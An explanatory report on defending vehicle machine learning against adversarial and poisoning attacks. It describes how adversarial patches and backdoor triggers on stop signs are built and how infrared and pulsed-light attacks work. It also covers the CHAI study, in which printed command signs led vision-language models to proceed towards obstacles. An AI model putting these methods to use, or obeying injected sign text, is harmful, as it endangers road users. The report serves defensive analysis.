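# Defences against adversarial and poisoning attacks on machine learning in vehicles, and how far they protect

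## How machine learning in a vehicle works and how it is attacked

In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from many recorded examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Carmakers use these models to read traffic signs, find lane markings, detect pedestrians and other vehicles and, in some cars, choose the path. The models do well on scenes that resemble their training examples, but they can fail on an input that someone has deliberately altered, called an adversarial example. They can also learn the wrong thing if someone tampers with the training examples.

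A car contains many machine learning models. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Hamon and colleagues, 2021), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, describes a mix of sensors, data collections and learning techniques, each handling a small task such as recognising signs or estimating another car's speed. An attack usually targets one of these models, and whether the car then does anything dangerous depends on the rest of the system.

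### From the camera to the brakes

As a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph, its camera might deliver 20 images a second. An object detector, a neural network that finds and labels the objects in a scene, outputs a list of boxes for each image, each with a label and a confidence score. A box counts only if its score clears a threshold. In *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) built and attacked a sign reader that works in two steps. A shape detector cuts out anything that looks like a sign, then a neural network labels the cut-out, and the system discards the result if the confidence is too low. The threshold keeps the system from mistaking advertising boards for traffic signs. It also helps an attacker who wants to hide a stop sign, because the attacker does not have to make the system read the sign as something else, only lower its score below the threshold.

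A single image rarely determines whether the system follows an object, because the next component, the tracker, links detections from one image to the next. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that the tracker starts following an object after H detections in a row and drops it after R misses in a row. Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, uses H = 4 and R = 6, while one research design uses H = 4 and R = 40. At 30 mph the car covers about 0.67 m between images, so Apollo drops a sign after roughly 4 m of unbroken misses and the research design does so after roughly 27 m.

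The planner takes the tracked objects and decides on a manoeuvre, here a halt at the stop line, and the controller turns the plan into braking and steering commands. With hard braking the car needs about 15 m to stop from 30 mph and about 20 m from 35 mph, so the sign must enter the tracker before the car is that close to the line. A detection error therefore matters only between the point where the detector could first make out the sign and the last point for braking. Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* that only the camera can read the sign, so lidar, which measures distance with laser light, cannot make up for the error.

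### Driver assistance, driverless cars and newer designs

The Society of Automotive Engineers sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 53 papers on attacks and defences in automated driving, summarises what the levels require of the driver. At Level 2, common in cars on sale, the system steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle would need no driver anywhere. For a defender, the main divide is between Levels 2 and 4, because a driver can still read a stop sign with a few stickers on it and brake, while a driverless car has to rely on its own software.

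The chain from detector to controller is a modular design, so engineers can inspect the list of objects passed between modules and write fixed safety rules around it. An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that turns sensor data directly into a path or a steering angle. It need not produce such a list, so a defence that works by checking boxes and labels may have nothing to check. In 2022 Shen and colleagues wrote that industry relied on modular systems and kept end-to-end ones for demonstrations, but that description is now four years old. At the time, more than 86% of research on attacks and defences was aimed at perception and about 6% at most at end-to-end driving.

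Vision-language models join an image network to a language model, so the system can describe a scene, explain a manoeuvre or choose one. Many share a ready-made image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safety in Embodied AI* that a weakness in a shared encoder spreads to every system built on it. Results from a stop-sign detector cannot be assumed to hold for these models without new tests.

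### When the attacker acts and what the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks by when they happen in the model's life cycle. An evasion attack happens once the model is finished and the car is on the road. The attacker changes the model's input but not the model, using stickers, posters or projected light, or newer methods that target the sensors directly. A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker adds altered examples to the training data or tampers with a pre-trained model that the carmaker buys.

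A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by poisoning and that stays dormant until a chosen visual pattern, the trigger, comes into view. Suppose the attacker adds training pictures of stop signs that bear a small yellow square and are labelled "speed limit". The model learns to read ordinary signs correctly, but it also learns to read a stop sign with a yellow square as a speed limit. It passes the usual tests because no test picture shows the square, then misreads the first real stop sign on which somebody sticks one. NIST notes that only backdoor attacks need control over both the training data and the later input. Shen and colleagues list one attack on an end-to-end driving model in which the trigger was on a roadside billboard. Because poisoning happens before the model is in use, checks on the data and on bought-in models have to happen before the car leaves the factory,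 while most measures against evasion run in the car.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, a black-box attacker does not, and a grey-box attacker has partial knowledge. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that white-box attacks are realistic even for commercial cars, because an attacker could buy or rent the same vehicle, query its sign-recognition system and train a close copy. A black-box attacker without that access can design an attack on their own model and hope that it also fools the target, which is known as transfer. This sometimes works because models trained separately for the same task tend to draw similar boundaries between classes. In the survey by Shen and colleagues, two thirds of the attacks were white-box and only 9.3% were black-box, so most published success rates apply to attackers who know the model in detail.

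Attacks also differ by goal. A hiding attack keeps a real object from being detected, and an appearing attack makes the system report an object that is not there. An altered stop sign that the model reads as a speed limit does both. Appearing attacks need a human check before they count, because a good copy of a stop sign would fool a person too. In the user study in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), 68% of participants mistook an earlier attack image containing the word "STOP" for a real stop sign, which disqualifies it, compared with 21% for the paper's own images.

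### How an attacker makes a patch

The commonest tool is the adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that covers one area and misleads a vision model. Its effect on a camera image fits in one line:

attacked image = mask × transformed patch + (1 − mask) × clean image

The mask is 1 for each pixel where the patch lies and 0 for every other pixel, so the pattern replaces the picture only there. "Transformed" means that the attacker first scales, tilts and shades the pattern to match how the camera would see it in that scene. The attacker then runs the model on the resulting image and measures how far the output is from the goal. For a hiding attack, this measure is how confident the model still is that the image contains a stop sign. The attacker then changes the patch's colours slightly to bring the output closer to the goal, and repeats the process.

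A patch tuned on one photograph tends to fail on the road. A sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so it is four times as wide at 10 m as at 40 m, and shrinking it blends neighbouring pixels, which removes fine detail. A change of angle skews the pattern, and sun, shade and the printer alter its colours. The attacker therefore optimises the patch for its average performance over many random combinations of distance, angle and light, a method known as expectation over transformation. The resulting patterns are coarse and strong. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks often need larger alterations than digital ones to work under these varying conditions.

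Optimising a patch for a wider range of sign sizes can make it less effective. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a patch optimised for signs 30 to 100 pixels wide hid the sign in 70.5% of cases on average over the approach. When they extended the range to 416 pixels, the figure fell to 51.9%, and the patch hardly ever worked between 5 and 20 m from the sign.

In the best-known demonstration, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. A classifier then read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Their formula adds the pattern to the sign's own colours instead of replacing them, and penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The classifier only labels a cropped picture of a sign and does not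 have to find the sign in a street scene. Lu and colleagues soon objected, in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), that full object detectors withstood the attack. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, Lu's group and two others later fooled the detectors of the day, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, though Lu's group needed large and visible changes to the sign.

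### Counting success

Clean accuracy is a model's performance on unattacked inputs, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked frames, or of attacked runs, in which the attack achieves its goal. Suppose a car's detector finds an untouched stop sign in 95 of 100 frames, which is a clean accuracy of 95%. With a patch on the sign, the detector misses it in 57 of those 95 frames, as well as in the 5 where it missed it before. The attack success rate per frame is then 57 out of 95, or 60%, but counting all 62 misses out of 100 frames gives 62%. If the same car drives up to the patched sign ten times and crosses the stop line once, the success rate per run is 10%.

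(For object detectors the usual measure of clean accuracy is mean average precision, or mAP. It rewards a detector for finding the real objects without inventing others, over the whole range of confidence thresholds, and averages the result over the classes of object.)

An attack can be measured at component level, by counting the frames in which it fools the model, or at vehicle level, by counting the runs in which it changes what the car does. Wang and colleagues measured how much the two results can differ. They printed attacked stop signs from earlier papers, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m, and fed the detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and brakes. The five combinations of attack and detector succeeded in 5.2% to 71.2% of frames, but none made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

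The tracker explains most of this. Under one of the attacks, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 m, just before the braking point at 30 mph. If misses are independent, the chance of six in a row is below one in a million. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the stretch of road that matters. One new patch hid the sign from the same detector in 94% of frames over those 5 m. Under the same assumption, the chance of six misses in a row is then about 69%, and the car failed to stop at the line in all ten runs. The average violation rate across the cases tested rose from zero to around 70%.

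The older attacks' original score of zero also depended on how hard the car braked. When the researchers gave the car gentler brakes at 35 mph, one of these attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. Gentler braking moves the deadline out to about 36 m, where the sign is small and easy to hide. All of these figures come from simulation, and they are harder to apply to cars on sale because many of those keep a sign in memory once they have read it, as Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. An attack's success rate per frame, whether high or low, is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the attack is until somebody has tested it on the whole car. In 2022, Shen and colleagues found vehicle-level tests in only 25.4% of the work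 they surveyed, and in 7.4% of the work on camera object detection.

### What a defence can aim at

A defence can try to prevent errors by making the model harder to fool or by cleaning its input. This may lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and that loss can outweigh the added protection. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions whether anyone should want a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny alterations but does worse on unaltered signs, which make up nearly all of its input.

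A defence can also try to detect the error and raise an alarm, for instance when the detected object conflicts with another sensor's data or the surrounding scene. Six of the nine defences that Shen and colleagues catalogued did this, and the other three tried to make the model more robust. None was claimed to rule out attacks. After an alarm, somebody still has to decide what the car does next, and a car that brakes at every false alarm is itself a hazard.

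The remaining aim is to keep the car safe even when the model is wrong. The 2018 paper supports this aim with examples from everyday driving. Stop signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the stop sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A self-driving car has to cope with all of this whether or not anyone attacks it. Slowing down at a junction where the camera detects no sign also protects against a hidden stop sign, but it doesn't help when a car brakes hard on a motorway because of a sign that does not exist.

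## Stating which attacks a defence must withstand

A claim that a defence works is incomplete without a list of the attacks it withstands, because a defence against attacks that hide stop signs from a vehicle may not prevent attacks that make it detect false ones. Security engineers describe these attacks in a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, knows, can access and can spend. A buyer can use it to compare two defences that their makers tested in different ways, and a tester can use it as a list of attacks to try.

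### A worksheet for a stop-sign recogniser

The table shows a completed threat model for a stop-sign recogniser in a car approaching the sign at 30 mph. The sums and times are examples that a designer would replace.

| Entry | Question | Stop-sign recogniser | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which outcome counts as a successful attack? | The car crosses the stop line without halting, or brakes for a stop sign that does not exist | Designer |
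| Driving conditions | Where, when and how fast does the car drive? | Town streets at up to 30 mph, by day and night | Designer |
| Knowledge | What does the attacker know? | The model, its parameters and the defence | Attacker |
| Access | What can the attacker touch or reach? | The sign, the roadside and the outside of a parked car, but not its computer | Attacker, unless the designer blocks the route |
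| Budget | How much can the attacker spend? | $1,000 | Attacker, up to a ceiling that the designer states |
| Time near the target | How long can the attacker work undisturbed? | Ten minutes at the sign, ten seconds at the car | Attacker, up to a stated ceiling |
| Visibility | What may other people notice? | Anything that passes for graffiti, dirt or advertising | Attacker |

The designer may specify the attacker's goal, because it describes the harm the car has to avoid, and the driving conditions, because the maker decides where the car may drive itself. The designer cannot assume that the attacker's knowledge is limited, since anyone can buy the car and study it. Limits on the attacker's money and time are reasonable as long as the designer states them and revises them when attacks get cheaper.

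Infrared attacks have become much cheaper. A projector that can cast a precise infrared pattern onto a sign costs tens of thousands of dollars. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that costs less than $50 and consists of an infrared torch shining through a pattern printed on transparent film. It is about 20 cm long, fits behind a bush and takes tens of seconds to set up. People see an ordinary sign, while a camera without an infrared filter records the pattern. The paper reports success rates of up to 100% and includes tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h (19 mph).

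Their threat model is narrower than those figures suggest. The attacker can submit images to the sign classifier and read the probabilities it returns, for instance through a debugging interface. The car relies on vision without a map, and its camera has no infrared filter. A designer can therefore block this attack by adding one, but Zimmer and colleagues note that a filter makes the camera worse in low light and at detecting lane markings.

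### Attack channels and the defences that miss them

A sticker or poster changes the surface of an object, such as a road sign, and the camera records that change accurately, so checks on the camera's condition or its data link to the computer find nothing wrong. Projected light also changes how a sign looks, but leaves no trace for a road crew to find afterwards. If the light is infrared, even someone inspecting the sign during the attack sees nothing unusual.

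Some patterns leave the label correct and change the distance. Stereo cameras measure distance by comparing where an object appears in the left and right images:

distance = focal length × camera spacing / offset between the images

If two cameras are 12 cm apart and have a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 7 m ahead is offset by about 17 pixels between their images. If the back of the car has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, the software may match each stripe with its neighbour. It would then calculate a distance of 5.4 m from an offset of 22 pixels, or 9.9 m from an offset of 12 pixels. A defence built into the object detector misses this error, because the detector still correctly reports a car.

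The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test of this weakness in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the pattern close enough to trigger a response such as braking. Fences and other regular patterns can cause the same error without an attacker. The university gives no success rates. *DepthVanish* (2025) found that simple repetition inside a small patch hardly works, since a patch at 7 m appeared to be at 7.1 m, and therefore turned to more structured patterns.

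Pulsed light interferes with how a camera forms its image. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for the bright parts of a scene and long ones for the dark parts, and merge them into one high-dynamic-range (HDR) image. The merging assumes that the light stays constant. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) breaks this assumption with a light that flashes 120 times a second. In a sensor with exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, the longest captures about six flashes and the shortest at most one. The exposures then record inconsistent brightness, and the merged image can come out too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

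On an iPhone 16 Pro, half the frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady light of matched brightness. Other cameras mostly produced brighter images. On one camera running without HDR, 27% of frames lost at least half their brightness, so HDR merging does not explain all of the darkening.

For the vehicle test, Domeke and colleagues used a comma 3X, a driver-assistance device that runs the open-source software openpilot. The car was parked, with the light 3 m in front of the camera. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, while a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. The screen stopped showing a path, but the researchers do not claim that detection, planning or control failed. In their simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 m and was slight by day. A car travelling at 30 mph has to start braking about 15 m before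 the stop line, and at that distance a similar light beside the sign would probably have little effect.

If a defence examines the image after the exposures are merged, the scene may already have disappeared from it. The researchers' prototype compares the exposures before merging and discards one that does not fit the others. It identified the corrupted exposure in all 756 simulated night cases and cut the median brightness error from 60% to 13%. However, the researchers corrupted only the longest exposure, and an attacker who knows the defence might corrupt several. The prototype also added 109 milliseconds per image, which is too slow for a camera that delivers one every 50 milliseconds.

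Attackers can also inject signals directly into a sensor, for example with ultrasound or electromagnetic interference against a camera, or with false laser echoes against lidar. A defence that looks for suspicious objects at the roadside misses these attacks, because the false pattern exists only in the sensor's data. *Blinded by the Beam* (Solanki, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier laser attacks on cameras needed constant adjustment to their aim, which made them hard to use in real time. Thermal cameras take less effort to attack, according to the University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked by heat* (2026). Heat sources in the surroundings can make them miss real obstacles or register false ones.

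An attacker must touch the car to put tape on a sensor. *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* (Laskov, 2026) describes an attack, presented by researchers from Munich in August 2026, in which a specific tape over a lidar or camera shifts its perspective. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies physical imperfections on the camera itself and notes that earlier attacks with stickers on the camera left consistent artefacts in the image. A defence that looks for sudden changes between frames would miss these artefacts because they are present from the first frame. A robotaxi operator can inspect the sensors before each shift, which private owners are less likely to do.

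With poisoned training data, a defence that checks camera images in the car has no altered input to find until the trigger appears.

An attacker may also use two channels at once. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026) combined infrared light with lidar spoofing in a simulation to exploit a system that merges several sensors. A threat model should therefore state whether it includes combined attacks, especially if the defence relies on one sensor to correct another.

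### Printed commands and the CHAI study

Vision-language models can read text, which gives attackers a channel that a plain object detector lacks. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a sign with a written instruction could take over a vehicle's decisions. Their attacker never touches the vehicle and does not know the model's parameters, but can query the model beforehand and knows its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

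The researchers designed each sign in two stages. First, a language model proposed short commands, received the results of trying them on a set of images, and proposed new ones. A search program then chose the command and its colours together. It looked for the sign that maximised

the number of images for which model(prompt, image with sign) = the attacker's chosen action

Searching over many images produced one sign that works from different views. One sign reading "Proceed" failed to make the driving system continue towards pedestrians, but changing only the colours made it succeed.

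The study's headline figure for driving, a success rate of 81.8%, comes from DriveLM, a system that asks a model a chain of questions about six camera images and then selects an action such as braking. Burbano and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o and pasted the signs digitally into frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. On frames not used to design the signs, the success rate was 81.9%, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL2.5, a model with openly available parameters, chose the attacker's action in 51.3% of trials on unseen frames. It also chose that action in 33.1% of trials without a sign, so much of the 51.3% is the model's own error.

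The DriveLM test did not involve a moving car. The closed-loop simulation used a drone, and a sign reading "Safe to land" diverted it to the unsafe roof in 92% of runs. The physical test used a miniature vehicle with another robot blocking its way. With a printed sign on the obstacle, GPT-4o gave the command to proceed in 87.8% of cases, compared with 4.3% without a sign. One output included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, but still recommended it because of the sign. Both rates measure commands given in response to photographs taken under varied conditions, not collisions. Both models date from 2024 and had no special training for driving, so a current driving system needs its own test.

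An attacker may not need to search for the best colours. When the aim was to make the car proceed, signs in plain colours such as black and white succeeded in 66.2% of the GPT-4o trials, compared with 84.2% for fully optimised signs. In the worksheet, this attack needs almost no budget and very little time at the roadside.

A defence that looks for the strange textures of adversarial patches is likely to miss a sign with a printed command, because the lettering is ordinary and the model reads it correctly. Testing only with patches can also make a system look safer than it is. On the drone task, an ordinary adversarial patch used against a third model, LLaVA, succeeded in 10% of cases when it covered 5.5% of the image, and in only 40% when it covered 64%. Blocking out all text would stop the printed commands, but a car on a public road still has to obey a sign held up by a road worker.

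### A small mathematical set and the open road

Researchers often prove or test a defence against one narrow set of changes. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common choice is every image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ 8/255 for every pixel value i

Here x is the original image. Cameras commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Such limits approximate the changes a person would not notice, and they are easy to calculate with. The main error in judging defences is to assume that a defence shown to work against this set of changes will also protect a vehicle on the road.

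A black sticker on a white letter covers only a small part of the image but might change a pixel value from 230 to 30, which is 200 steps, or 25 times the limit. Tape that shifts the camera's view by one pixel can change values by more than the limit along every sharp edge. In the general road scenes of the pulsed-light test, median brightness rose by between 63.5% and 73%, enough to lift a value of 100 to about 170. A defence proved for the small set might still cope with such images, but the proof is no reason to expect that it will.

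The set is also too wide because it lets the attacker adjust every pixel of sky, road and bonnet separately, which nobody can do with stickers or a lamp. An attacker would need access to the image data inside the car to do that, and could then replace the whole image.

A more useful set is built from the quantities that an attacker controls. For pulsed light, Domeke and colleagues list the height, distance, angle, strength and flash rate of the source. They treat the camera's height, its frame rate and the surrounding light as operating conditions, although an attacker can of course wait for night. Their model of the light that reaches the camera is

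light received ≈ κ × strength × g(angle) / (horizontal distance² + height difference²)

where κ stands for fixed optical factors and g describes the shape of the beam. At equal height, doubling the distance cuts the light to a quarter. A designer could then require protection against any lamp of up to 20 W, at 3 m or more and at any flash rate. For stickers, the corresponding limits are the share of the sign they cover, their number and the colours that a printer can produce.

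### How much effort real attackers make

Defending against a wide range of attacks takes money and testing time, and many laboratory attacks assume access that real attackers may not have or effort they may not make. The CHAI attacker knows the system prompt, the infrared attacker can read the classifier's probabilities, and the pulsed light works best in the dark from a few metres away. A designer who prepares for all these attacks may neglect more common faults.

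Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, dismissed the CHAI attack on similar grounds. It told Ismail (2026), in *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked With Nothing But Ink*, that such an attack would be a concern only if one vision-language-action model handled all sensing and control. It said its own system combines several models with safety rules, and its maps would reduce the weight given to a new sign that other cars had ignored. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail that vision-language models had not yet governed a production car on their own. These industry statements came without test results. Radar and lidar may well detect pedestrians on a crossing that a sign directs the car to enter, but they cannot determine whether a left turn is legal, so they would offer less protection against a sign that directs a car the wrong way into an empty one-way street.

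There is little evidence of attacks outside research. According to *BSI*, a heise online article on a report by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, the office evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents in vehicle IT between February 2024 and March 2025. Of the 59 it classified, 46 came from security analyses or research, and the office described criminal exploitation as still rather rare. Most cases required physical access to the car or proximity to it.

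The reports cover problems such as hacked entertainment systems and exposed location data, so they don't show how often machine learning is attacked. Such a collection could also miss attacks on road signs, because stickers on a sign look like vandalism and a car that fails to stop there appears to have a faulty detector.

Designers can use this evidence to decide which attacks to deal with first, but it does not justify ignoring the others, because cars stay in use for years and attack tools spread. The code for the infrared and CHAI attacks is public, so a later attacker need not repeat the research. For the stop-sign recogniser, stickers and posters are the first priority, because they are cheap and need no contact with the car. If a vision-language model helps to choose the manoeuvre, plain printed commands are equally urgent. The infrared device comes next for any camera without a filter.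 A robotaxi operator can rely on a daily inspection of the sensors to find tape, provided that the threat model includes the inspection and somebody carries it out.

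## What manufacturers do and what the rules require

Carmakers publish little about how they defend against adversarial and poisoning attacks. Researchers have described dozens of defences, and guidance documents recommend some of them, but only a few are publicly known to be used in cars on the road.

### Measures in cars, in guidance and in papers

The best-documented measure in production cars is the memory for road signs that Wang, Xie and colleagues found in many of them. Carmakers may have added it for reasons other than defence, such as keeping the current speed limit on the dashboard.

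Evidence for other measures comes from the companies themselves, as with Mobileye's account of its combined models, safety rules and maps. Audi (2025) describes procedures for assessing threats (including those that arise at suppliers), monitoring its products for attacks and restoring security afterwards. An outsider cannot tell from these procedures whether Audi's sign recogniser would still read a sign correctly if an attacker put a sticker on it. In 2025, the head of product cybersecurity and privacy innovation at the supplier AUMOVIO gave a talk on detecting and preventing evasion attacks, advertised in Automotive IQ's *Securing AI in Mobility*. The talk is evidence that the company studies such defences, but not that its products contain them.

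Guidance documents recommend more defences than companies confirm using. Wallace Ruiz's slides from the testing company DEKRA, *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* (2026), list measures for each type of attack. He recommends validating and cleaning the training data, training on attacked examples, and version control with integrity checks against poisoning. For bought-in models, he adds supplier checks and a bill of materials that records what went into the model. He recommends robust training and checks on the model's input and output against evasion. The slides give no figures for how much any of these measures helps.

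Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the supplier ZF and the testing company TÜViT have drafted 50 technical requirements for AI in vehicles. *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications* (Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, 2023) describes the requirements and a trial audit that used three of them.

The research literature is far larger. In *Defenses against Evasion Attacks in the Eyes of Automotive Industry*, Wainakh, Schwalbe and colleagues (2025) compared 78 published defences with requirements they drew from industry standards and automotive practice. They argue that carmakers struggle to choose among defences because earlier reviews sort them by method and rarely assess whether they meet a carmaker's needs. A TU Darmstadt biography describes Wainakh as a security researcher at the supplier Continental Automotive.

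| Measure | Where it stands | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of signs already read | In production cars | Findings by Wang, Xie and colleagues on cars on sale |
| Several models combined with safety rules and maps | In production, according to the supplier | Mobileye's statement to a journalist, without test results |
| Procedures for assessing and monitoring threats | In use at a carmaker | Audi's own description, which covers cybersecurity in general |
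| Techniques for detecting and preventing evasion | Under study at a supplier, use in cars unknown | AUMOVIO's talk, advertised by Automotive IQ |
| Training on attacked examples, input and output checks | Recommended | Slides by Wallace Ruiz |
| Data validation, integrity checks, supplier checks | Recommended | Slides by Wallace Ruiz |
| Test of accuracy under worst-case conditions | Recommended, and tried on a research model | Trial audit by Alagarswamy and colleagues |
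| Comparing a camera's exposures before merging them | Research prototype | Simulations by Domeke and colleagues, who found it too slow for live use |
| The 78 defences against evasion | Published research, use in cars unknown | Review by Wainakh and colleagues |

The table may understate what carmakers do, because companies have good reason to hide their defences from attackers. A fleet operator or a carmaker buying a camera system can still ask for details under a confidentiality agreement. A useful answer names the measure, the software version that contains it and the attacks tried against that version.

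### What practitioners report

Surveys of machine learning practitioners give a rough idea of how often companies see attacks and what makes them act. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, anonymously surveyed 139 practitioners recruited through their own contacts and online communities. The largest groups worked in healthcare (12.9%) and IT security (10.8%), so the results describe industry in general rather than carmakers.

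Twenty-four participants (17.3%) had seen somebody get round one of their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary IT attacks such as stolen computing power, and nine gave answers too vague to classify.

Two of the five attacks involved image recognition errors that led autonomous vehicles to plan dangerous paths, but the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. Carmakers will often have trouble telling whether an error was deliberate, because they can see from a camera log that the model misread a sign but not why. Another participant reported deliberate poisoning. Workers at a partner company, hired to label training data, feared that automation would take their jobs and delayed or sabotaged the labelling. A carmaker that sends its road images to an outside firm for labelling runs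 the same risk.

Grosse and colleagues also counted how many of seven kinds of precaution each organisation had taken, such as documentation, fail-safe plans and incident response. Organisations had taken more of them where participants had seen a circumvention (p = 0.012), expected an attack (p = 0.013) or worked for an organisation with more experience of running models (p = 0.004). The size of the organisation made no significant difference. A survey taken at one time cannot prove that incidents lead to precautions, but the results suggest that companies act once they have seen or expect an attack. If carmakers behave the same way, their defences will stay modest while confirmed attacks on vehicles are rare.

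Participants who considered evasion irrelevant to their work most often said that an attacker could not reach the model's input. That may be true of a hospital's internal records, but a car's camera records public streets, where anyone can put up a poster. For poisoning, the most common reason was that outsiders had no access to the training data. This is less convincing for a carmaker that uses public datasets, outside labellers or pre-trained models.

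*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) concluded from interviews with 28 organisations that practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models and to detect and respond to attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites another interview study, which attributes low awareness to companies' focus on making a product work. None of these studies focused on vehicles, and there seems to be no public survey of how many carmakers use any particular defence against adversarial examples or poisoning.

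### What the laws and standards ask for

Before a carmaker can sell a model in Europe, it needs type approval, an official confirmation that the model meets the rules. The main cybersecurity rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which is in force and covers both the vehicle and the maker's system for managing cyber risks. The maker has to assess and reduce the risks and test its measures, but it largely chooses the tests itself. *Automotive Cyber Security*, from the German carmakers' association VDA, explains that ISO/SAE 21434, an engineering standard from 2021, helps makers meet these duties.

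Both documents were written with conventional software in mind. Alagarswamy and colleagues found that neither contains specific guidelines for AI, and BSI (2023) described important automotive regulations as largely lacking AI-specific features. The duty to assess risks is broad, so an approval authority could still ask how a car copes with stickers on stop signs, but it would have no official figure to judge the answer against.

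Safety standards deal mainly with faults and difficult conditions, not with attackers. ISO 26262 covers failures in a car's electronics, and ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera dazzled by the sun. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025) cites research concluding that neither approach adequately addresses the safety problems of AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, should fill part of this gap. While it was still in preparation, Alagarswamy and colleagues described it as defining risk factors for weaknesses in how AI behaves in vehicles.

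The EU AI Act is much more explicit about attacks, but most of it does not apply directly to cars. The Act, in force since 1 August 2024, requires data security, human oversight, robustness and an assessment before sale for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Article 15 lists data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples among the attacks that these systems must address where appropriate. Article 2 exempts type-approved vehicles from nearly all the high-risk duties, but the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for these vehicles under vehicle approval law. Carmakers could therefore later face a duty to resist adversarial examples under a vehicle regulation.

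Two further documents give technical advice on AI in general. The *Mitigation Strategy Report*, published in 2021 by the European standards body ETSI, describes defences against poisoning, backdoors and evasion. A draft European standard, prEN 18282, is meant to support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. Even when finished, it would not automatically bind a carmaker whose vehicles fall outside those requirements.

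| Document | Status | Does it mention adversarial or poisoning attacks? | Does it set a test or pass mark for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | In force, compulsory for type approval | No AI-specific provisions, according to Alagarswamy and colleagues | No |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Published in 2021 | No AI-specific guidelines, according to the same paper | No |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024 | Unclear from public descriptions, which concern the safety of AI | No public pass mark |
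| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024; high-risk duties apply later and mostly exclude type-approved vehicles | Yes, both | No |
| ETSI *Mitigation Strategy Report* | Published in 2021 as advice | Yes, both | No |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | It supports duties that cover both | No public pass mark for vehicles |

The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

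Researchers have asked for firmer rules for some time. *Robustness testing of AI systems* (2021), a case study on traffic signs, called for compulsory test criteria for random and deliberate disturbances. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (2024) proposes a structure for security audits that begins by rating how concrete a threat is. The four levels range from theoretical research without a particular application to a weakness that somebody has exploited in practice. Auditors could use the scale to decide which attacks to test first, but they would still need to decide what counts as a pass.

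### The trial audit of a sign recogniser

In the project AIMobilityAuditPrep, which ended in 2022, BSI and ZF tried to turn general duties into requirements an auditor can check. According to BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), suitable standards and test methods for the risks of AI in cars were still missing. The team picked out the parts of existing safety and security standards that were relevant to AI and reworded them for neural networks. The resulting 50 requirements cover performance, robustness, explainability, monitoring and documentation over a system's whole life.

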